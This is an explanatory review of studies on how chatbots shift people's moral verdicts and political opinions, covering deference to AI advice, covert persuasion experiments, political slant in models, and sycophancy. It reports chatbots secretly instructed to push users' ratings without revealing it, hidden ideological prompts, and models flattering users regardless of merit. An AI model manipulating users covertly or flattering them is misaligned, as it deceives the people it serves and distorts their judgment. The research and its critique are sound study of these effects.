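Suppose the laptop's owner keeps her promise after talking to a chatbot. She may have deferred to the chatbot's recommendation. Or the chatbot may have pointed out that her uncle has probably stopped looking for another laptop, and she was convinced that this mattered, as she would have been if she had heard it from someone she distrusts. Both can happen at once, and a slider rating doesn't distinguish them. If she later learns that the chatbot gives random advice, she still has grounds for her verdict only if the reason convinced her. She can also apply that reason to similar cases, whereas if she had only deferred, she would have to ask again.

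People often and rightly defer to others on matters of fact, as when they believe a physicist about states of matter. Many philosophers think morality is different, and that something is wrong with a person who believes eating meat is immoral only because a priest or a friend says so. They argue that such a person does not develop moral understanding, does not act from her own character and adds nothing to her community's moral thinking. Supporters of artificial moral advisors reply that results matter too, and that an advisor with fewer biases could lead people to act better. Landes and colleagues side with the critics of deference. They add that deferring to a language model is worse than deferring to a thoughtful friend, because the model produces likely text whether or not it is true. This last argument would weaken if models gave reliably good advice, but the argument about moral understanding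 would still hold.

Their third experiment tried to distinguish deferring to the chatbot from being convinced by its reasons. The helpful AdviceAI recommended the egoistic option to all 663 participants. One group got the usual advice with sensible reasons. Another got the recommendation followed by a neutral retelling of the dilemma, which kept the length similar. A third got the recommendation with absurd reasons, for instance that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated when they sell for only $200.

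Advice without new reasons moved people about 7 points towards the egoistic option. The results imply that advice with sensible reasons moved them about 10 points, a difference that could be due to chance, even though participants said the sensible advice contained better reasons and made them rethink more. Advice with absurd reasons moved people 7 points in the opposite direction, which the researchers had not predicted and treat with caution. Landes and colleagues conclude that people apply a "seems good enough" rule of thumb, going along with a recommendation unless something in it is plainly wrong. This fits the trolley results, where a recommendation without reasons worked as well as one with reasons.

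However, the experiment can't distinguish deference from other explanations. The retelling of the dilemma mentioned the $300 offer, the main reason for selling online, but everyone had already read about it. Arguments can add little when a person already knows all the considerations on both sides. A recommendation may also remind someone of a reason she had thought of and set aside, in which case she is neither deferring nor convinced by anything new. Researchers could separate these explanations from deference by using dilemmas in which the reasons include something the participant doesn't know, such as how much the uncle depends on the laptop.

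When Costello and colleagues stopped their chatbot from using evidence and reasoning against conspiracy beliefs, it lost about two-thirds of its effect. Its evidence was new to many believers, whereas people already know that $300 is more than $200. Moral advice may therefore persuade through its reasons when a moral question depends on facts, as with farrowing crates, and because people defer to the chatbot when it does not.

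### When people know that the advisor is a machine

People say they trust machines less on moral questions. In four experiments with 2,604 people, Myers and Everett (*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*) found that participants trusted human moral advisors more than AI ones that gave identical advice, and distrusted advisors who reasoned in a utilitarian way. People may still find AI advice useful, though. For *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) had GPT-4 answer dilemmas from The Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times*. The 187 judges, who included business students, scholars and clergy, found its advice about as useful as the columnist's. When they had to choose, 57% preferred the AI's.

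*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) is the widest test of whether distrust protects people from the influence of AI moral advice, with 6,896 participants in 12 countries. Participants trusted human advisors more than AI ones, especially when the advice was utilitarian. They still moved their judgments towards the AI's advice, and moved them further when it was deontological, as in Wolff's trolley experiments. Everett, Claessens and colleagues write in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (2026) that the shifts were similar for AI and human advice.

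Everett and colleagues use this result to separate three things that people call trust: judging that a system deserves trust, feeling willing to rely on it, and actually relying on it, for example by changing an answer. In the standard psychological model, each leads to the next. With moral advice, people rely on the system while showing little of the first two, so a survey in which people say they distrust AI on moral questions is a poor guide to whether its advice will change their judgments.

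Everett took part in several of these studies, but researchers working independently of him report the same thing. Wolff found no meaningful difference between AI and human advice in any of the four experiments. In one, participants saw an AI and a human disagree, and they followed the advice they found more helpful, regardless of its source. Only the trolley experiments gave any hint that the label matters. In all three comparisons in the table above, the gap was smaller when the advice carried ChatGPT's name, by 17, 14 and 5 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the first came close. People may discount a chatbot's moral advice a little, but labelling it as AI clearly doesn't stop them from following it. Political messages and conversations gave the same result.

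### Two weeks after the conversation

These experiments measured judgments minutes after the advice, and Landes and colleagues suspect that the shifts fade quickly because participants were deferring to the advice. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked participants again two weeks later and report that the shifts had lasted.

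In one experiment, 53 people recruited through the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23, rated eight mildly immoral events from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one event, a manager promoted his relative despite her poor performance, and in another, a teacher hit a student's hand with a ruler. Participants also rated how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved. After rating each event, they spent five minutes with a chatbot based on Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, speaking aloud and reading its replies. For four of the events, the chatbot discussed the event and secretly tried to change the participant's rating. For the other four, it discussed something harmless, such as whether cats or dogs are better. Participants then rated the event again, and 47 of them rated the events a third time online 14 to 16 days later.

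The first rating determined which way the chatbot pushed. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, for example by mentioning the pressure the person was under or the chance of undoing the harm. If it was below 5, the chatbot stressed points such as foreseeable harm and the duties of the person's role. At exactly 5, it picked a side at random. It was instructed to ask questions and never reveal which way it was pushing.

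| Conversation about the event | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter judgment (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient judgment (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

On a 0 to 100 scale, the immediate shifts would be about 16 points towards strictness and 6 towards leniency. Teng and colleagues write that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the ratings moved only a little further in both cases, and those changes could easily be due to chance.

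Because the chatbot pushed every rating towards the middle, its effect is hard to separate from regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. Answers on a scale vary partly by chance. Suppose a man's settled view of the teacher with the ruler is a 6, but he gives an 8 because he is in a bad mood on the day of the experiment. When someone asks him again two weeks later, he will probably answer something closer to 6, even if nobody has tried to persuade him. Regression to the mean therefore pulls high ratings down and low ratings up, as the chatbot did. The neutral row in the table can't show this because it averages high and low first ratings, and their opposite drifts cancel out.

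Teng and colleagues responded by splitting the neutral events into those people had first rated above 5 and those they had rated below. Right after the neutral conversations, ratings in both groups were unchanged, whereas ratings of the events the chatbot had argued about had shifted. Regression to the mean therefore can't explain the immediate shift. The neutral ratings may not have changed because people remembered the number they had given five minutes earlier.

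The check is less reassuring for the later ratings. Between the end of the conversation and the follow-up, neutral events with high first ratings fell significantly without any persuasion, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed where they were. The researchers take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But if only the neutral ratings fell, the gap between the two narrowed, so the effect shrank over the two weeks relative to similar events. To show how much of the effect remained, the researchers would need to compare the change from the first rating to the last for persuaded and neutral events that started equally high. They tested the two parts of that period separately and did not report the whole. For events with low first ratings, the neutral ones also drifted upward, and there were too few people for a clear result.

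The researchers could have avoided the problem by randomly assigning which way the chatbot argued about each event. The chatbot would then have argued for even more strictness in half of the cases with high ratings, and regression to the mean would have affected both halves equally. The experiment gives good evidence of an immediate shift but weak evidence about its size two weeks later. The section on whether the changes last compares this with follow-ups of other kinds of persuasion.

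### Did participants notice?

Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because they rated the persuading and the neutral chatbot as about equally likeable and equally convincing. These ratings are weak evidence. With 53 people, a real difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Participants could also like a chatbot and still notice that it was trying to persuade them. And the ratings of how convincing the chatbots were aren't directly comparable, because they concerned different topics, such as cats and dogs or a teacher's ruler.

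The researchers did not ask participants whether they thought the chatbot had been trying to change their minds, or in which direction. Participants rated each event on the same scale before and after the conversation, so some of the shift may be a demand effect. The researchers reduced one source of social pressure by using an experimenter who did not understand Chinese, the language of the conversations.

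### Changed verdicts and changed values

The paper's title refers to moral values, but the participants only rated events. The event in which a manager promotes his relative was described in one sentence, which left out his reasons and whether anyone suffered. If a chatbot mentions pressure he may have been under, a participant may imagine a milder story and rate the event as less immoral, while still caring about fairness as much as before.

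The punishment ratings are also evidence against a deep change. They moved slightly in the chatbot's direction right after the conversations, but two weeks later they no longer differed overall from the ratings of people who had neutral conversations. When the chatbot had argued for leniency, punishment ratings did not change reliably at any point. When it had argued for strictness, they were higher only at the follow-up. Teng and colleagues reply that the chatbot was instructed to argue about immorality, not punishment, and that psychologists treat the two as separate responses. Both points are fair, but someone who had truly come to take favouritism more seriously would probably also want it punished more.

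As with the farrowing crates, a better test of values is whether a shift carries over to cases the chatbot never mentioned, as doubts about one conspiracy theory spread a little to others. The Hong Kong experiment could be used for such a test because three of its eight events involve favouritism: the manager, a judge who takes a case in which his friend is the defendant, and a player who passes the ball only to his close friends. If a participant became more lenient about the manager after discussing him, and also about the judge, whom the chatbot had not discussed, that would suggest she minds favouritism less in general. Teng and colleagues do not report this comparison, and 53 people would probably be too few for a precise estimate.

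*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) sets a similar standard, arguing that meaningful moral persuasion should outlast the conversation and affect people's attitudes and decisions on real-world issues. Hypothetical dilemmas about trolleys and laptops don't meet this standard.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 American military cadets who spent three months on a course with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and check targets. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. Afterwards the cadets faced a war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians to sacrificing all the civilians to save the soldiers. They chose once without advice, then again after the assistant recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, which meant sacrificing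 the civilians.

Thirty cadets changed their answer, 49% of those advised by a robot and 48% of those advised by a person. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians even if more soldiers died. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed their answer again, and 16 returned to their original answer.

Tossell and colleagues interpret the other 14, who finished somewhere new, as showing a lasting change. But those cadets gave their final answer immediately after the second piece of advice, and no one asked them again later, so it may only reflect that advice. How much a soldier's life should count against a civilian's is one of the most basic questions in military ethics, yet almost half of the cadets revised their answer after one recommendation, and nearly all of those revised it again after the next. They probably cared about both soldiers and civilians throughout, and each recommendation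 drew their attention to one of them rather than changing their values.

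## Answers from models that were not told to persuade

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers decided in advance which way the model should push users' opinions. Most people who use a chatbot don't ask it to push them toward a view. They ask what a strike was about or what a party proposes, and any slant in the answer comes from the model itself. Fewer researchers have studied these ordinary answers, and they have found smaller shifts in opinion.

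### Summaries of two little-known events

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, asked 1,912 Americans to read short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and of a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. One group read Wikipedia accounts. Another read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked only to write as a historian and teacher. Two more groups read GPT-4o summaries that the researchers had deliberately given a liberal or conservative framing. All the summaries were factually accurate but differed in tone and emphasis.

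Participants then gave their opinions on related questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| What participants read | Average opinion (1 to 5) | Difference from Wikipedia, on a 0–100 scale | Standardised effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
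| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +2.5 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +5.3 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −2.8 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved readers about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones, and about a quarter as far as a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, although the model that wrote the default summaries had not been asked to persuade.

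The evidence that default summaries change opinions is weaker than the evidence for liberal framing. With about 480 people reading each version, a difference of 0.1 on the five-point scale is barely statistically significant. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no detectable effect on any group. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each one. Liberal framing shifted opinions by similar amounts in all three groups, while conservative framing reliably shifted only conservatives' opinions.

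The researchers attribute the default shift to a latent bias in GPT-4o, meaning a slant it acquired in training. The experiment shows only that GPT-4o's account left readers more liberal than Wikipedia's did. Wikipedia's account might itself lean one way, and there was no group that read nothing. A separate check gives better evidence of a slant in the model, because GPT-4o also tended to produce liberal framings of similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans, even when the request did not ask it to act as a historian.

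The team deliberately chose obscure events. Karell, the senior researcher, says in Dolan (2026), *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably not have changed people's opinions, because those opinions are already firm. The 2.5-point result therefore applies to subjects people know little about, which may be the ones they look up most often.

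Conversations with language models swayed registered voters' opinions of political candidates in a 2024 experiment by Potter and colleagues, cited in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026). Shu and colleagues count the experiment among the evidence on models' own leanings.

In *AI's hidden bias* (Yale University, 2026), Karell calls the effects modest but says they "could compound" in people who often ask chatbots for facts. The Yale experiment involved one sitting, so it couldn't test whether the effects compound.

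### Where a slant comes from

A model can pick up a slant at three stages, and a user can't tell from an answer which one caused it. The first is the text it learns from. If labour historians wrote most of the accounts of the Seattle strike in that text, the model's summary will probably emphasise what they emphasise, even if nobody at the company intended it to.

The second is human feedback. Developers pay people to compare pairs of answers and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. If the raters, or the guidelines they work from, favour some ways of discussing welfare or policing, the model learns to favour them too. Raters can also cause a slant indirectly, if they reward a considerate tone and considerate language is more common on one side of an argument.

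Company rules are the third source. A developer can give a chatbot instructions that apply to every conversation, and can change them at any time. Shu and colleagues recount that xAI's Grok posted racist and antisemitic material on X in 2025 after a change to its instructions permitted "politically incorrect" claims. Chatbots have historically skewed liberal, "sometimes deliberately so", according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, which warns that companies now face political pressure to move them to the right.

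*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports that several families of models were more likely to adopt a user's position when the user was left-leaning, and that further training on different political material could change this pattern substantially.

The source of a slant matters for regulation. The New Republic reports that in 2026 the American Federal Trade Commission proposed treating the steering of chatbots by companies toward "undisclosed ideological objectives" as possible consumer fraud. That wording describes a hidden instruction well but a slant from training text poorly, because nobody chose the latter as an objective. A reader of the Seattle summary would be influenced in the same way by either kind of slant.

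### What audits find

Researchers audit models by putting many political questions to them and scoring the answers. A review, *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), concludes that most larger models lean slightly to the left on average, and that their leaning varies with the language of the conversation. It also varies between companies. When the *Washington Post* tested popular chatbots in 2026, ChatGPT gave left-leaning arguments most often, while Gemini tended to present both sides, according to Hindi (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*

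An average such as "slightly left" poorly describes the answers any one user gets. A model could be well to the left on policing and well to the right on trade and still average out near the centre, but a user who asks only about policing gets the left-leaning answers. Some leanings don't fit on a left–right scale. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that six chatbots backed a policy about 70% of the time when it already existed, but only about 34% of the time when the same trade-off was presented as something new. This tendency would favour the left in a country with a generous welfare state and the right in a country without one.

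That result also shows how much depends on the wording of the question. A survey of a person's politics assumes that the person has roughly the same views on Tuesday as on Monday, and this is a weaker assumption for a chatbot. During the 2024 American election campaign, a team at MIT put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost daily. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports that the answers were easy to steer and that the traits models associated with each candidate drifted over time. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) warns that models may also adjust their political stance to hints about the user, including the assumptions built into a question. Then there would be no single default to measure, and the slant a user met would partly be their own. (The next section deals with answers shaped to please the user.)

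Many audits make models choose a side, which they often avoid in ordinary use. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) found that under neutral instructions models mostly declined to endorse persuasive political messages, though some declined more than others. This difference between audits and ordinary use matters less when users ask for a verdict. Danish researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and four other families of models to take positions on statements from the online quizzes that match Danish voters with candidates. They concluded that chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026).

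Audits measure what models write, not how it affects readers. A consistent lean could have no effect on opinion if users discount it, and some do when they suspect it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. The conversation corrected the belief 28% less when people had first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their party. Accusations of bias may therefore reduce chatbots' influence, whether or not the accusations are true, and even when the chatbot is right.

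### A slant that users are not told about

Since a default slant is weak and hard to identify, some researchers have deliberately added a stronger one. Fisher and colleagues (2025) had 299 Republicans and Democrats talk to a chatbot that was either neutral or secretly biased. According to PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*, the software created the bias by adding a line such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat" to everything a participant typed. Participants gave an opinion on a subject few of them knew, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to end), used the chatbot to learn more, and gave their opinion again. In a second task, they played a mayor dividing $100 among education, welfare, public safety and veterans, then discussed the budget with the chatbot and revised it.

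Participants' opinions and budgets both moved towards the chatbot's side, even when it opposed their own party. Democrats gave more to public safety after talking to the conservative version, according to GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*. People who knew more about AI moved somewhat less, but noticing the bias made little difference, just as warnings failed in the writing experiments. The chatbots seem to have worked mainly through framing, with one presenting a budget as a question of security and the other as a question of fairness. However, they were instructed to be radical, which is much stronger than any slant the audits describe, so the experiment shows what a company or a hacker could do with a chatbot but gives little evidence of what an ordinary one does.

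A second experiment tested whether chatbots can change opinions without arguing openly. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 336 Americans how much the country should spend on defence, on a scale from 1 (substantially less) to 8 (substantially more), before and after a conversation of at least six exchanges with a chatbot. One version favoured a smaller budget, one favoured a larger budget, and one was neutral. All three used the same accurate facts. The researchers told the two slanted versions to "persuasively convince" the user while steering the conversation subtly, so the experiment tested hidden advocacy rather than framing alone.

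Support for defence spending rose by 0.18 points with the chatbot that favoured a larger budget, fell by 0.44 with the one that favoured a smaller budget, and fell by 0.25 with the neutral one. Relative to the neutral chatbot, the first effect is 0.43, or about 6 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The second is 0.19, which could be due to chance. Even the first effect warrants some caution because attrition was high. The analysis left out 178 of the 514 people recruited, including people who stopped before the sixth exchange.

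The figures in Wise and colleagues' study don't support the backfire effect they also report, in which people move further from a chatbot whose values they reject. A third of conservatives (12 of 35) wanted more defence spending after talking to the chatbot that argued for less, but so did a quarter (9 of 35) of those who had talked to the neutral one. Of the liberals who talked to the chatbot that favoured more spending, over half kept their original answer, and the share who moved towards wanting less was slightly lower than after a neutral conversation.

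The experiment is one of the few that offer some evidence about values, because participants also rated spending on national security, crime prevention, schools, science and the environment. None of these ratings differed detectably between the three groups. If the chatbot had made people care more about security in general, support for national security spending should also have risen. With about a hundred people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect on these ratings.

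In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the subject and made sure that people discussed it. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead let the subject come up on its own. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to use one of two chatbots for eight weeks. One was unmodified. The other secretly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy, but only when the policy came up. A third group used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

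Eight weeks with the secretly slanted chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes/no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. The 0.034 is an average over everyone who had the slanted chatbot, including people who hardly mentioned the policy, so a slanted answer may still affect someone who reads one. But the small average does mean that an assistant secretly slanted on one issue gets few chances to influence users on it. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) makes the same point about AI in general, arguing that most people will go on consuming little political news however much AI they use.

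Kalla's result weighs against Karell's suggestion that small effects compound, at least for a slant on a single policy. The result may not extend to a default slant, which can affect answers on any subject with a political side, from the history of strikes to the causes of crime. A user would therefore encounter it more often than an argument about one policy. No experiment of this length has tested a slant that broad.

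### What people would otherwise have read

Whether a slanted answer changes anybody's politics also depends on what it replaced. Tappin (2026), who co-wrote the British persuasion experiments with Hackenburg, argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that a chatbot's effect must be measured against an alternative, and that the choice of alternative can change the sign of the effect as well as its size. A drug, for example, may do better than a placebo and worse than the existing treatment. Researchers who want to know what chatbots do to society should therefore compare them with what people would have done without them, which for a political question is usually a web search, a newspaper or nothing.

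*Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with search engines in a study of 1,147 people in the UK. Each participant used one or the other to research two of four subjects (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy). Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements on all four subjects before and after the research. The chatbots were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Mistral, with no special instructions.

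People who did research came to believe true statements more and false ones less, and the two tools were about equally effective. Chatbot users took 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for users of the other tool. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), where most of the researchers worked, concludes that concerns about chatbots' effect on politics "may be somewhat exaggerated".

The best estimate is that chatbots and search worked equally well, but the data don't rule out a real difference. The researchers decided beforehand to treat any gap smaller than 0.05 on their statistical scale as negligible. The plausible range for the gap ran from −0.09 to 0.13, which extends past that limit in both directions, so the study couldn't show that the two were equivalent. The effect of doing research at all was 0.26, so search could have been a third more effective than chatbots, or chatbots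 50% more effective than search. Tappin describes an American experiment on crime rates and vaccine safety that also found no detectable difference between ChatGPT and web search, which makes a large gap less likely.

Researching a subject moved people towards progressive statements about it and away from conservative ones, by almost the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. If the experiment had compared chatbots only with doing nothing, this shift would have looked like the left-wing bias that the audits report. The web and the models trained on it may share a slant, or accurate information on these four subjects may favour the progressive statements. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because both tools draw on much the same material.

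This does not contradict the Yale result either. A difference as small as the one between GPT-4o's summary and Wikipedia's could easily be consistent with Luettgau and colleagues' data. Wikipedia is also a particular text that many volunteers have edited towards a neutral tone, while a search leads different people to different pages.

Luettgau and colleagues ran a further experiment with 1,711 people, in which they told GPT-4o either to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction changed what people learned, but the persuasive one could still have shifted individual beliefs. The model argued for a randomly chosen side, so some participants heard a case for a true statement and others a case against it. The analysis measured how much people came to believe true statements over false ones, and shifts in opposite directions would largely cancel out in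 that average.

Researchers in Canada built a chatbot version of a voting advice application, a tool that compares a person's priorities with the parties' policies. They tested it in three experiments with nearly 2,900 voters under 35 who had no party affiliation. Macdonald (2026), writing for the University of Toronto, reports that participants learned much more but that the chatbot had no effect on whether they took up a party. These voters had the least party loyalty to overcome, though many may not have wanted a party in the first place.

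Chatbots look less impressive when compared with better sources. Tappin cites a 2026 review of experiments that compared chatbots, mostly versions of ChatGPT, with scientific information written by expert bodies such as the World Health Organization. The chatbots left people with beliefs that were sometimes more accurate, sometimes equally accurate and sometimes less accurate than the expert information did. In another study, fact-checks by the early ChatGPT-3.5 helped people less than ones designed by researchers. So the same chatbot could improve someone's knowledge if they would otherwise have read nothing, but leave them less well informed than if they had read an expert report.

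The European Union's AI Act has the same problem. It bans manipulative systems that lead people to "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", if significant harm is likely. Tappin notes that neither the Act nor its guidelines specify what "otherwise" means. The comparison could be with a person using no AI, a less slanted version of the same AI, or the sources they used before.

The alternative to asking a chatbot is also changing. Luettgau and colleagues point out that most search engines now put AI-written summaries among their results, so an experiment that compares a chatbot with a web search increasingly compares one model with another. Browsing records show that people click through to the original websites less often when such a summary appears, but not what those people would have read on paper or heard from a friend.

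## Chatbots that agree with the user

Language models tend to agree with users or approve of them regardless of merit, which researchers call sycophancy. This can also affect ordinary answers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example that a chatbot will probably say yes whether a user asks if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. The tendency comes partly from training on human feedback, because the people who rate answers tend to like agreement.

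A reply that agrees with a user doesn't move them to a new position, but it can make them surer of the one they hold. Suppose a woman is 70% sure that she was right in a quarrel with her sister. An honest friend would side with her 80% of the time if she was right and 30% of the time if she was wrong, so if the friend sides with her, she can reasonably raise her confidence to 86% (0.56 ÷ 0.65). If a chatbot sides with nine users in ten whether they are right or wrong, its agreement is no evidence, and she should stay at 70%. But if she takes it for an honest friend, she will be 86% sure after it agrees with her once and 94% sure after it agrees again.

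*A Rational Analysis* formally describes how such overconfidence develops and tests this account on 557 people who had to discover a hidden rule. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) interpret the result as a sign that AI may increase confirmation bias, the habit of interpreting new information as support for what one already believes. Their own experiment, described last in this section, suggests the opposite.

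### Why agreement would push people apart

A chatbot that argues for one side can shift the average opinion, while one that agrees with each user can push opinions further apart without changing the average. For example, if two voters rate a policy at 40 and 60 on a 0 to 100 scale, a chatbot that argues for the policy might move them to 45 and 65. This raises the average from 50 to 55 and leaves them 20 points apart. A chatbot that agrees with each of them might move them to 35 and 65, which keeps the average at 50 but leaves them 30 points apart.

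A chatbot that agrees with everyone can make supporters and opponents more extreme without changing the average opinion, because the two shifts cancel out. Studies of sycophancy therefore measure extremity, meaning distance from the middle of the scale, or compare people who leaned in opposite directions at the start. The average can still move when most people lean the same way. If nine in ten voters start out in favour and the chatbot pushes each voter 5 points further in the direction they already lean, the average rises by 4 points.

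### Quarrels and apologies

The best-known evidence concerns people's moral judgments of their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models approve of what users do. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, human advisers approved 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. The models sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, although the forum had decided against the poster in every case. They also approved of 47% of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

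The headline figure is that models approve 49% more often than people do. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports this as a relative increase, but 49 is also the average of the three gaps in percentage points (48, 51 and 47). If the figure means percentage points, the models' approval rate on ordinary requests for advice would be about 87%, more than twice the human rate.

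Two features of the method may exaggerate the gap. The rates count only replies that clearly approve or disapprove, which made up fewer than a third of the typical model's answers to the advice questions. The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers chose only posts where the forum had sided against the poster, so any judge who sometimes disagreed with the forum would score above zero, even without a tendency to flatter.

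Cheng and colleagues then tested how approval affects people. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In a third, participants recalled a real conflict they had had, such as one about excluding someone, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers told the model to treat the participant's actions as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or the opposite.

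Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been on a scale from 1 to 7. They used the same scale to rate whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The researchers averaged these three ratings to measure willingness to repair the relationship. The table shows the rating after approval minus the rating after disapproval.

| Experiment | People | How right they felt (1 to 7) | Willingness to repair (1 to 7) |
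|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released an earlier version of the paper in October 2025, covering the first and last of these experiments, with 1,604 people. On a 0 to 100 scale, the live chats made a difference of about 17 points to how right people felt and 8 points to their willingness to repair the relationship. These effects were smaller than in the imagined disputes, perhaps because participants knew more about their own quarrels. In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote to the other person, and 75% of letters contained an apology or admission of fault after disapproval, compared with 50% after approval.

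Neither a warmer tone nor an AI label changed these judgments, although people trusted the replies less when they thought an AI had written them. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which suggests that they worked by giving people little reason to apologise over eight rounds of conversation about a quarrel.

These experiments can't show that approval made people surer than they would have been on their own, because Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot, no group without a chatbot, and no ratings from beforehand. The 1.04-point gap therefore combines the effects of approval and disapproval, much as the gap between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots combined the effects of both. The moral advice experiments found that chatbots change people's verdicts by contradicting them, so the disapproving chatbot probably accounts for part of the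 gap. The researchers say they left out a neutral reply because people often took neutrality as approval. That is reasonable, but it also means that a neutral chatbot might have left people nearly as sure of themselves as a flattering one.

### Three weeks of flattery

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot. The researchers made it by calling the model a second time to remove approving language from its replies. Cheng and Lee were co-authors.

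In their longest experiment, 1,364 Americans either used no chatbot or discussed personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging one in 12 sessions over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where approval might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the flattering chatbot felt no more certain of their views than people with the neutral one, and were no less humble about their opinions. They did feel more certain than people with the challenging one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did.

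These results support the suspicion that much of the difference Cheng and colleagues found may come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. The comparison isn't exact, because Ibrahim and colleagues asked about certainty and blame and did not use the same questions about being right or apologising.

Flattery affected how people saw their friends and families. In a single-session experiment with 592 people, those who had talked to the flattering chatbot expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (d = 0.18) and felt less need to discuss the problem further (d = 0.26). After three weeks, people with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives,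 with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for the neutral chatbot.

These differences are small, and the researchers had classed satisfaction as an exploratory measure. People with the flattering chatbot spent as much time with others as everyone else did. The shift towards asking the chatbot rather than friends for advice appeared early and then held steady, so three weeks of use gives little sign that the effect builds up. Still, a friend who says "you were a bit harsh" is one of the main checks on a person's view of her own conduct. A flattering chatbot could weaken that check if it makes talking to the friend seem like hard work, though no one has yet shown that it does.

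### Politics

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect on political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In the first, described by Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, 1,083 people discussed gun control with GPT-4o. One version of the chatbot affirmed their view, one questioned it, and one had no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. Everyone rated their opinion and their certainty before and after the conversation. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

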